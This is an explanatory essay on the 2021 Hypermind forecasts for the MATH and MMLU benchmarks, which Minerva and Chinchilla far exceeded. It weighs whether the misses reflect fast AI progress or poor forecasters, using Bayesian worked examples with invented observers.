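# Beaten AI forecasts: evidence of fast progress or of poor forecasters

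## The 2021 forecasts of MATH and MMLU and what happened

In August and September 2021, several dozen paid forecasters predicted how well AI would do on MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics contests. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters' best guess for the top score at the end of June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual figure was 50.3%.

People now cite this result in broader arguments, especially about when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A person's timeline is the set of probabilities they give to the possible arrival dates, and a short timeline puts a lot of weight on the next several years. If a score that forecasters expected around 2025 came in 2022, maybe everyone's timeline should get shorter, or maybe these particular forecasters were bad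 at their job and people should listen to them less. How much truth there is in each explanation depends on details that people tend to leave out when they retell the story, such as how the same forecasters did on the other questions in the contest.

### The two tests

MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems to compare progress over time. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) took 12,500 problems from American competitions for talented students and graded them by difficulty from 1 to 5. A system has to produce its own answer rather than pick from a list, and a program checks whether the final answer is right. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick if he has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, because he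 can pick one pair of yellows or six pairs of different colours.

People find MATH hard too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%). A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right (90%) and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors. With only six people and 20 problems, this is a rough comparison, and the researchers presented it as one.

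The AI systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. These scores were low and, more discouragingly, they rose little with model size. Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, had been getting better at most text-based tests as developers gave them more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On MATH, adding parameters hardly helped. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%. The 6.9% came from a version of the older GPT-2 with only 1.5 billion parameters, which had first been trained on a large extra set of mathematics exercises. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend line and found that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They called this impractical and concluded that big gains would need new algorithms, but did not say when those might come.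 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the group, later recalled that at least one person had told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, leans more on knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One of the medical questions describes a man whose surgeon removed his thyroid and tied off several blood vessels in the left side of his neck. He now has too little calcium in his blood, and the test-taker must say which of four vessels the surgeon damaged. (It is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, which supplies the glands that regulate calcium.)

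Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on 95th-percentile scores on the exams behind the questions and educated guesses where they had no data. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, but very unevenly, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training in answering questions, scored 48.9%. Smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance, so making models bigger plainly helped on MMLU, unlike on MATH.

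### The contest

Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, is a co-author of both benchmarks. In August 2021 his research group commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform on which professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. The contest covered MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether systems can recognize what happens in short videos, and an "adversarial" version of the image-recognition test CIFAR-10 uses pictures with small changes meant to fool the system. For each benchmark, the forecasters predicted the best score that anyone would report by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) later repeated the rules, under which a score counted even if the developer kept the model private, provided the result appeared in a paper or an official announcement. For MATH, the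 developer could train the model on anything except the test problems.

Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years. By Steinhardt's count, 60 to 70 people took part, so the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per question. Two papers from the AI company DeepMind give slightly higher numbers of forecasters, with 77 in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) and 73 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

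Many retellings call Hypermind's forecasters superforecasters. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, uses the word for any generalist forecaster with a strong track record, which in practice mostly means a record on short-range political and economic questions. Good Judgment, the company that certifies "Superforecasters", is stricter and currently considers only candidates who have forecast on at least 100 questions on its own site, according to its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. Hypermind's forecasters were professionals, but a bad result for them doesn't necessarily count against superforecasters in this narrower sense.

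Each forecaster gave a forecast distribution, a set of probabilities for every possible score, which provides a range as well as a best guess. A 90% credible interval is the range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result. Others can use such intervals to check calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many 90% intervals, about nine in ten results fall inside them. Platforms of this kind typically pay forecasters by a formula that earns them the most, on average, when they report the probabilities they really believe.

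For MATH, the forecasters' combined best guesses were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. These look timid in hindsight, but at the time they seemed very bold to Steinhardt, who had helped build the test. He wrote that he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but he could not see how they had reached their numbers.

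### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Best reported score | Difference in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Two of the four results fell outside the 90% intervals. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, two or more misses would have happened only about 5% of the time. But the questions were not independent, because MATH and MMLU both test language models and a single unexpected advance could make both forecasts wrong. The 5% figure therefore somewhat overstates how poorly the forecasters did.

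In both of the big misses, progress was faster than forecast. That fits a slow bias, a consistent tendency to predict slower progress than occurs. Overconfidence alone, which means giving ranges that are too narrow, would produce misses in either direction. But two misses are far too few to distinguish these explanations, and the fourth row of the table is evidence against a slow bias, because AI systems coped with the doctored pictures less well than the forecasters had expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, since resistance to deliberate manipulation is a safety property, and it was lagging while raw ability improved quickly.

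MMLU scores quickly overtook the forecasts. The contest stopped taking entries at the end of September 2021. About ten weeks later, DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60.0%, which *Scaling Language Models* noted was already above the 57.1% forecast for June 2022. In March 2022, another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (the contest recorded 67.5%), passing the 63.4% forecast for June 2023 fifteen months early.

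Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, set the MATH record of 50.3%. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced the result in *Minerva* on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so if the question had closed one day earlier, the forecasters would have been almost six points too high.

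This makes the 37.6-point gap an unreliable measure of the forecasters' error. Measuring the error in time is safer. They did not expect a score around 50% until about June 2025, so it came about three years early, and moving the date by a day or even a few months hardly changes that.

Google's scoring method doesn't explain the miss either. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Minerva got the 50.3% by answering each problem 64 times and keeping the most common answer. With a single answer per problem, it still got 33.6%, more than the forecasters had predicted for June 2024. They had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely for June 2022, according to a 2023 post by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. The earlier warning about size held up, since PaLM, the general-purpose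 model from which Google built Minerva, got only 8.8% at the same size.

Neither test is much use any more for telling the best models apart. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* records a top MMLU score of 86.4% by June 2023, close to the estimate for human experts. By 2025 a model had scored 97.3% on a 500-problem selection from MATH. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems have since got perfect scores on the far harder problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2026.

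### Surprising progress or bad forecasters

Steinhardt reviewed the results in July 2022 and asked whether progress had been surprising or the forecasters had just been bad. He returned to the subject later that year in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* Both can be true. Forecasters who consistently predict progress too late deserve less trust, and their bias is also a reason to expect progress sooner than they say. Still, the two explanations have different implications for how much a person should change their timeline.

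The argument that these forecasts missed because AI progress was fast depends on how many people underestimated it. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than Hypermind's forecasters did, and he suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher expected slower progress still, though he had no recorded predictions to check. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, who used software that let them draw any distribution they liked. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they had given roughly a three-in-four chance that AI would do worse in 2026 than it did in 2022. If people with such different incentives and tools all predicted too little progress from the evidence of 2021, a natural explanation is that AI was improving faster than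 that evidence showed. AI timelines based on the same evidence are then probably too long. One participant in a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* argued that because the forecasts had all erred in the same direction, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected.

On the other reading, June 2022 is mostly evidence about the forecasters who were surprised. Twenty dollars a question does not buy much research, Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, and the forecasters may have been more familiar with geopolitics. They also had warnings they could have used: MATH was months old, researchers had tried only a few models on it, and scores on new benchmarks had jumped before. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the top score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of release. Someone who knew this and already expected sudden jumps would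 have learned from Minerva mainly that Hypermind's forecasters had not expected them. In the same discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, a reply warned against changing one's mind much over a few data points. It cited an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which had found weak evidence of the opposite error, with users expecting more progress than occurred. The reply granted that MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that record. On this reading, the beaten forecasts are a good reason to discount the Hypermind forecasters' next predictions of test scores, but a much weaker reason to change one's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

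## How one missed forecast changes beliefs about AI and about the forecaster

Nobody can directly observe how fast AI is progressing overall or how good a forecaster is, but anyone who hears about a beaten forecast already has some opinion on both. The miss should change both opinions, and basic probability theory is enough to estimate by how much.

The main tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a miss had a 12% chance if AI progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio in favour of fast progress is then 6. Someone who gave fast progress a 30% chance before the miss had odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 18 to 7, or a 72% chance.

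"Fast" here means that AI is improving quickly in general, which is what people's timelines depend on. It has to mean more than a quick rise in the one score the forecaster got wrong, since nobody disputes that rise.

This calculation is too simple because the 12% and the 2% depend on who made the forecast. Results often fall outside a bad forecaster's ranges, even when AI is doing nothing remarkable, but rarely outside a good forecaster's. So the calculation needs a second unknown, the quality of the forecaster.

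### Treating a forecast as data

Decision analysts, who study how to make choices under uncertainty, worked on this problem in the 1970s. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of consulting experts that fully fits the Bayesian view of probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief and changes with evidence. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, describe a decision maker who starts with their own probabilities, treats whatever the expert says as an observation, and updates on it. To do this, they have to specify how likely the expert was to give each possible answer in each possible state of the world.

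People do something like this whenever they see a doctor. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, treat the doctor as a diagnostic instrument. This means asking what probability of appendicitis the doctor would give for a patient who has it, and for one whose pain has another cause. If the doctor says 80% to both, neither patient learns anything about whether they have appendicitis.

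Forecasts that err in a known way can still be useful. Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist who keeps announcing a 2/3 chance of rain, when it rains on only half of those days. A listener who knows this can treat the meteorologist's 2/3 as 1/2.

Sometimes the right correction makes the listener more confident than the expert. In a made-up example from Lindley and colleagues, the listener thinks rain and no rain equally likely, and expects the forecaster to put the chance of rain at around 73% before wet days and around 27% before dry ones, with some scatter. When the forecaster says 67%, the listener should believe 75%, and when the forecaster says 82%, the listener should believe 92%, because this forecaster leans the right way but stays too close to 50%.

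### A worked example

Ana and the numbers in this example are invented. She hears that an AI system scored above a forecaster's 95th percentile, the value the forecaster gave it only a 5% chance of exceeding. Before hearing this, she thought there was a 30% chance that AI progress was fast. She also thought there was a 60% chance that the forecaster was sound, meaning well calibrated, and a 40% chance that the forecaster was poor. She treated the two questions as independent.

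Ana also needs to estimate how likely the miss was in each case. If the forecaster is sound, she thinks the miss had a 12% chance with fast progress and a 2% chance with slow progress. If the forecaster is poor, she puts the chances at 50% and 20%.

The 12% is consistent with sound forecasting, which requires only that results exceed the 95th percentile 5% of the time overall. The forecaster doesn't know whether progress is fast or slow, and so has to give one range that covers both. Results have a 12% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. The overall chance is 0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 2% = 3.6% + 1.4% = 5%.

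The same calculation gives 29% for the poor forecaster, which is bad but not absurd. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) note in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* that many people's 90% ranges contain only about 40% to 60% of results. If the misses split evenly above and below the range, 20% to 30% of results land above it.

Ana multiplies her prior probability for each combination by the chance of the miss under that combination. The four products add up to 14.6%, the probability she should have given the miss before she heard about it. She divides each product by 14.6% to get her new probabilities.

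| AI progress | Forecaster | Before | Chance of the miss | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Sound | 18% | 12% | 2.16% | 15% |
| Slow | Sound | 42% | 2% | 0.84% | 6% |
| Fast | Poor | 12% | 50% | 6.00% | 41% |
| Slow | Poor | 28% | 20% | 5.60% | 38% |

Her probability of fast progress, the sum of the two "fast" rows, rose from 30% to about 56%. Her probability that the forecaster is sound, the sum of the two "sound" rows, fell from 60% to about 21%. She has learned a lot about both, and it would be a mistake to draw only one of these conclusions.

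If Ana had known that the forecaster was sound, the likelihood ratio for fast progress would have been 12/2 = 6, and she would have ended at 72%. If she had known that the forecaster was poor, the ratio would have been 50/20 = 2.5, and she would have ended at 52%. She didn't know, so she had to average the chance of a miss over both possibilities. That chance was 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 50% = 27.2% with fast progress and 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2% with slow progress, which gives a ratio of about 3. The ratio is much closer to 2.5 than to 6, even though Ana started out leaning towards "sound", because most misses come from poor forecasters.

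### Explaining away

Before the miss, Ana thought that the speed of AI progress had nothing to do with the quality of the forecaster. Now she links the two, because fast progress and a poor forecaster would each help explain the miss. If the forecaster's record made her certain that the forecaster was sound, her probability of fast progress would rise from 56% to 72%, and if it made her certain that the forecaster was poor, that probability would fall to 52%. Similarly, proof that AI progress is fast would raise her probability that the forecaster is sound from 21% to 26%, and proof that it is slow would lower it to 13%.

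In *Bayesian Networks*, the computer scientists Pearl and Russell (2010) call this pattern "explaining away". For example, a wet pavement makes it more likely that it has rained and that the sprinkler is on. Seeing that the sprinkler is on then makes rain less likely again, although sprinklers don't prevent rain.

Two causes of the same effect do not always compete like this. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013) work out when they do in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*. Explaining away happens when the chance of the effect with both causes present, multiplied by its chance with neither, is less than the product of its chances with each cause alone. For Ana, the causes are fast progress and a poor forecaster, and the condition holds because 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010 is less than 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024. The condition means that a miss by a sound forecaster has to be stronger evidence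 of fast progress than a miss by a poor one.

That is usually true, but it can fail if the poor forecaster's only fault is ignoring the possibility of fast progress. Results might then exceed the forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time if progress is slow, but 70% of the time if it is fast. The likelihood ratio for this forecaster is 14, more than twice the sound forecaster's. With these numbers, the miss raises Ana's probability of fast progress to 82.5%, and finding out for certain that the forecaster was poor would raise it further, to about 86%.

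Doubts about a forecaster also connect otherwise unrelated questions. Smith and von Winterfeldt credit this point to Harrison, who showed in a 1977 paper that it causes practical difficulties. In Ana's case, the chance that the forecaster's next 95th percentile will fail rises from 15% at the start to 30% after one miss. If it does fail, her probability of fast progress rises to 74%, and her probability that the forecaster is sound falls to 6%. The second miss has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3 for fast progress, compared with 3 for the first, because she already doubts the forecaster by then.

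This calculation assumes that the two results have nothing in common beyond the general pace of AI and the quality of the forecaster. The MATH and MMLU results had more in common than that, so a person who counted them as two separate misses would change their beliefs too much.

### What it would take for the miss to mean nothing

In Ana's example, saying that the forecasters were just miscalibrated doesn't justify keeping the same beliefs about AI. People often respond to a beaten forecast this way, and they usually mean that the rest of us don't need to change our minds about AI. We can work out how far Ana would have to change her numbers before that followed.

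Her initial trust in the forecaster has surprisingly little effect on how likely she ends up thinking fast progress is. If she had begun 90% sure that the forecaster was sound, she would have ended at 64% for fast progress instead of 56%. If she had begun at 30%, she would have ended at 53%. Whatever her initial trust, she would have ended between 52% and 72%.

The 20% input matters much more. It is her guess about how often results exceed a poor forecaster's 95th percentile when AI progress is slow. The table shows what happens when she changes only that guess.

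| Chance of the miss if progress is slow and the forecaster is poor | Likelihood ratio for fast progress | Fast, after the miss | Sound, after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 | 69% | 25% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 56% | 21% |
| 35% | 1.8 | 43% | 16% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 35% | 13% |
| 65% | 1.0 | 30% | 11% |

At 50%, a poor forecaster misses just as often when progress is slow as when it is fast, so those misses carry no information about AI. Ana still moves from 30% to 35%, because the forecaster might be sound. She stays at 30% only in the last row, where results exceed a poor forecaster's range more often when progress is slow (65%) than when it is fast (50%), and it is hard to think of a real forecaster like that.

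The other way to justify no update is to be certain both that the forecaster is poor and that the forecaster's misses are unrelated to how fast AI is progressing. Someone might have good grounds for believing both, but these are much stronger claims than that the forecaster is miscalibrated. A miscalibrated forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow or in the wrong place, and high scores will normally land above those ranges more often when AI is progressing quickly. Miscalibration is therefore a reason for a smaller update, and it justifies no update only under special assumptions.

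Ana has used only the fact that the score was above the 95th percentile, but the MATH score was far above it. A miss that large may be weaker evidence of fast progress than a narrow one. Suppose that a sound forecaster has a 0.2% chance of missing by this much if progress is fast and a 0.02% chance if it is slow. For a poor forecaster, suppose the chances are 20% and 10%, because very large misses mostly come from the forecaster's own blunders. Then the forecaster is almost certainly poor, the overall likelihood ratio for fast progress is only about 2, and Ana ends with a 46% probability of fast progress. These numbers are invented, like the others, and different ones would give a larger update. But the example shows that someone can take the size of the 2021 miss seriously and still conclude that most of it reflects on the forecasters.

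### Three kinds of poor forecaster

A single category of "poor" forecasters is too crude for anyone deciding what to do about their timeline. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025), a psychology paper on how people judge sources, replaces a single measure of reliability with two, a source's bias and its expertise. In one experiment, participants had evidence on how well a government's policies worked and then heard a source make a claim that could conflict with it. They could infer that the source was biased or that it didn't know much. The researchers then tested how this inference affected participants' response when the same source talked about a second policy.

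For AI forecasts, it helps to distinguish between overconfidence, a bias toward predicting slow progress, and ignorance of the subject. People who base their timelines on overconfident forecasters should put more probability on transformative AI arriving very soon and on it arriving much later than the forecasters said. Their middle estimate can stay the same.

If a forecaster tends to underestimate the speed of AI progress, readers should move that forecaster's timelines earlier. The more consistent the bias, the more useful the corrected forecasts are, because a consistent error is easier to correct.

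Slow bias can be very hard to spot in advance because it looks like skill for long periods. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then forecasters who say 0% have a better record than those who say 2%. The essay suggests that people who train on short-range questions may learn that things change more slowly than they expect, and that this lesson could mislead them over longer periods.

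An expert can easily have both faults, and Clemen and Lichtendahl show how to correct for each. Their method uses one multiplier to move an expert's middle estimate and two more to stretch the range below and above it, and it estimates all three from the expert's past answers. They tried it on seven experts who had estimated how many radar-tracked objects went into orbit in each of 26 years. One expert's 90% ranges missed 18 times out of 26, when two or three misses would have been normal, and the same expert's middle estimates tended to be about two and a half times too high. For one further quantity, the correction lowered this expert's middle estimate from 712 to 335 and widened the range from 572 to 865 to a range from 2 to 1,490.

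Clemen and Lichtendahl had 26 results for each expert, and critics have long complained that this kind of correction can require a lot of data. It takes a run of misses to tell overconfidence from slow bias, because the test is whether the misses keep falling on the same side. Until then, a person can use the records of similar experts, as Clemen and Lichtendahl did. For a hypothetical new expert in the same field who had no record and gave a range of 400 to 500, their method produced a range of 38 to 1,202.

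Ignorance of the subject is different, because no adjustment will fix it. Smith and von Winterfeldt distinguish calibration from "resolution", the ability to tell cases apart and give them different probabilities. An expert can have one without the other. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could still be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, and would then rarely be surprised by the results. So an ignorant forecaster usually makes a striking miss only if they are also overconfident.

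If the forecast was wrong because of the forecaster's ignorance, moving or stretching their dates doesn't help, because the dates never contained much information. That leaves other evidence, such as past rates of progress or the views of people who know the subject better, which may point to an earlier or later date. Someone who never relied on the forecaster has no reason to change their timeline because the forecast was wrong.

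In practice nobody knows which of the three faults caused a miss, so people have to spread their probability across all three. Correcting two of them can make transformative AI seem closer. Correcting a bias toward slow progress moves the whole timeline earlier, while correcting overconfidence adds probability to both the next few years and the distant future.

### Whose surprise counts

Ana's likelihood ratio of 3 applies to anyone who accepts her four conditional chances, but its effect depends on what they believed beforehand. Ben, another invented observer, was already 95% sure that AI progress was fast. The miss raises this only slightly, to 98%, but lowers his probability that the forecaster is sound from 60%, the same starting point as Ana's, to 26%.

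Carla initially gave fast progress only a 5% chance. After the missed forecast, she raises that to 13%, and her probability that the forecaster is sound falls to 15%, lower than Ana's or Ben's. She blames the forecaster more than they do because she thought fast progress was so unlikely.

Real people seem to reason roughly this way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people heard simple claims from various sources. Participants changed their view of a source's reliability depending on how expected its claim was, and gave a claim more or less weight depending on its source.

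Carla's response is reasonable after one miss, but she could blame the forecaster every time. Philosophers call the assumptions that connect a theory to a particular prediction auxiliary hypotheses, and "the forecaster was sound" is one of these. Gershman (2019), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people can protect their main beliefs from failed predictions by blaming auxiliary hypotheses, and that this can be rational. But the excuse becomes less plausible as misses by different people accumulate. If three different forecasters missed on the high side, on three unrelated questions, Carla would go from 5% to about 58%, because all three would have to be poor or unlucky for her original view to be right. If the three had all made the same mistake for the same reason, she would be right to move much less.

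Ben's position is comfortable, so plenty of people will be tempted to claim it after the fact. Someone who says the MATH result didn't surprise them should be able to point to something they wrote down in 2021. Vague optimism about AI isn't enough, because an optimist who would have put the June 2022 score at 15% was as wrong about this question as the forecasters were.

People who deferred to the forecasters adopted their expectations, so a missed forecast surprises them too. Steinhardt, for example, expected slower progress on MATH than the 2021 forecasters did, but deferred to them. The result surprised him anyway, and would have surprised him even more if he had kept his own view.

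Morris argued in the 1980s that adopting an expert's probability unchanged is right when the expert is well calibrated, the decision maker has no leaning of their own, and the two opinions are independent. According to Smith and von Winterfeldt, he called these conditions "quite restrictive".

Morris had proposed a different rule in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) for people who do have an opinion of their own. They should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own, then rescale so that the results add up to 100%. If someone thinks an event has a 30% chance and the expert says 5%, the rule gives about 2%, which is lower than either. That makes sense if the two reached their views from different evidence, but if they both looked at the same evidence, the rule counts it twice. Clemen replied in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) that the rule leaves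 out any connection between the two opinions, and that anyone who tries to include one has to make the difficult assessments Morris was trying to avoid.

In 2021, everyone who thought about the MATH benchmark had seen the same few very low scores. An observer who agreed with the forecasters at the time had little independent evidence for that view, and shouldn't now count their shared error as two separate failures.

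### Where the numbers come from

One objection is that Ana made her numbers up. She has no records from which to count how often poor forecasters miss when AI progress is fast and when it is slow. Someone who wants a different answer can choose different inputs, and the arithmetic then makes the opinion they already had look more precise than it is.

Lindley and colleagues, who developed the method, called assessing the inputs the major practical obstacle, and said it remained to be shown that anyone could supply them for problems of real interest. They also saw a philosophical difficulty. If the expert's probabilities need checking, then so do the observer's, and so do those of whoever checks the observer. They could stop this regress only by assuming that someone in the chain is consistent. They thought that assumption was tolerable because people who make careless judgments can often find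 their own inconsistencies later with pencil and paper.

Ana treated the speed of AI and the quality of the forecaster as unrelated before the miss, but Simon French, then at the University of Manchester, pointed out to Lindley and colleagues that an observer's opinion of an expert may depend on the observer's own view of the subject. People who expect slow progress may well have rated the 2021 forecasters highly because they found them sensible. For these people, the two unknowns were already linked before the miss, so the "before" column of Ana's table would need different numbers.

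Philosophers of science have long argued about a more general version of this problem, which they call the Quine–Duhem problem. When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think there is no solution, but offers a better Bayesian one. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (2022) argues that the Bayesian approach fails to settle which assumption deserves the blame. It says scientists often do settle this by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately from the main theory.

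That is good advice for Ana, and she can follow it while keeping her table. She can check how the same forecasters did on questions unrelated to AI. If their ranges contained the right answers as often as they expected, general overconfidence becomes a less likely explanation, and she should look more closely at slow bias, ignorance of AI and fast progress. She can also check whether their misses on AI questions are all in the same direction.

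*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* warns that Bayesian reasoning works only if the truth is among the possibilities a person has considered. The essay suggests that with AI it often isn't, and notes that observers in general, including researchers devoted to the dangers of AI, failed to foresee the rise of language models. "Fast" and "slow" are not the only possibilities, since AI could be advancing quickly on problems with checkable answers and slowly elsewhere. The essay still argues against abandoning probabilities for something like scenario planning, which may assume even more about the shape of the future.

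The exercise is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, but the 56% should not be read as an estimate of anything. Lindley and colleagues defended their own model partly by arguing that it draws attention to the data a person would need. Two people who disagree about how much the MATH miss should affect timelines can each fill in the four chances. They may well find that they agree on three of them and differ on how often poor forecasters undershoot when AI progress is slow. A longer record of forecasts by the same kinds of people would help them settle that, whereas arguing about whether the forecasters were any good would not.

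## Why the 2021 forecasts were too low

A missed forecast is weaker evidence about AI if the forecaster would probably have missed anyway. Hypermind's forecasters had little money to win in 2021 and used awkward software, and they may have known more about geopolitics than about AI. If these handicaps caused the miss, people without them should have done better.

### Pay, software and expertise

The average prize of $20 per question overstates how well the first year paid. The whole contest, including two questions about computing use, had $30,000 in prizes, but only $3,000 was for the 2022 results. Split evenly among the questions, this comes to $500 for the MATH question that closed in June 2022, or about $8 per participant. Few people will spend days reading machine-learning papers for a share of $500, even though good forecasters could win more than the average.

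Hypermind's software capped the width of some distributions and, unlike Metaculus, didn't let forecasters add a second, flatter curve for unlikely high scores. One participant, commenting on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, recalled that the cap had badly constrained some predictions. They also thought Hypermind's forecasters were less informed than those elsewhere, and suspected that the least informed guessed too low because the software showed them the current scores.

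Steinhardt later accepted part of this criticism, writing that these particular forecasters hadn't seemed especially good at AI questions or hadn't tried hard enough.

The best evidence of avoidable error comes from the following year. By July 2022, Minerva had scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects that make up a third of MMLU, compared with 54.9% for Chinchilla. Combining Minerva's score on those subjects with Chinchilla's on the rest gives 74.2% overall. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, so the forecasters thought it more likely than not that no single system would match that combined score a year later. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt said at the time that the forecast looked too low. The result was 86.4%, far outside the forecasters' range.

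### Forecasters without these handicaps

Eli Lifland, who wrote *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, had one of the best records in the contest. He ranked ninth on Metaculus's overall leaderboard and first on the leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting site. But his forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks were both far off.

In his review of the contest, Steinhardt cited Lifland's MATH forecast as evidence that the software wasn't to blame, since Lifland had not complained about it on that question. Lifland replied that the review's chart showed his forecast for a different question, and posted the right one, which he called "not really more flattering". He had not reached the software's width limit on MATH, though he would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves. Even then, he thought it 90% likely that the result of 50.3% would have been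 above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he had complained about the limit in his notes at the time, and he gave a 40% chance that freer software would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The software is therefore a much better explanation for his MMLU miss than for his MATH miss, though it accounts for only some of the former.

Samotsvety's forecast is a better test, because its forecasters had better pay, better tools and more interest in AI than Hypermind's. They still expected slower progress. Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by June 2025, but Samotsvety thought the score would probably be no higher than 50.3% even in 2026.

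However, these two checks overlap because Lifland belonged to Samotsvety. People who work together and read the same things tend to make the same mistakes.

Steinhardt's own expectations are a weaker check. He thought Hypermind's forecasts were bold, but he never wrote down a number. He also had the impression that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, which *AI Forecasting Two Years In* attributes to "informal hallway conversations". When AI experts gave formal predictions for a small reward in 2022, they did better than the generalists, and he became more optimistic about what experts can do with some training and the right incentives.

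The checks make it unlikely that low pay or poor software made the MATH forecasts too low. Ana, the invented observer who had to divide the blame between the forecaster and fast progress, could therefore give less weight to carelessness. She would still have to consider that everyone may have misread the same few scores in the same way and so expected slower progress.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

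Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 38.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of technical text, roughly half from scientific papers and half from web pages with formulas. Programs that clean up web text for training often strip out mathematical notation, but Google kept it so that Minerva could learn from the formulas. The largest version of Minerva trained on only part of this text, but it scored 33.6% with a single answer per problem, compared with 8.8% for PaLM.

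Minerva also wrote out its reasoning. Before each problem, the researchers showed it four others with worked solutions, and it wrote its own solution in the same style. A language model predicts each new word from the text so far, including its own, so it can use the intermediate steps it has written down. PaLM presumably got its 8.8% with the same four examples. If so, writing out the steps helped little without the mathematical training.

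Majority voting, which kept the most common of Minerva's 64 answers to each problem, added the rest. It helps because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. If a system is right on three attempts out of ten and no single wrong answer comes up more than twice, the right answer wins the vote.

The researchers checked whether Minerva had memorized the problems. They took 100 problems that a mid-sized version had solved with the most agreement between attempts, searched the mathematical web pages for them and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and the scores did not consistently fall. They then read a sample of solutions and estimated that about 8% of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Those answers inflated the score a little, but most of the improvement was real.

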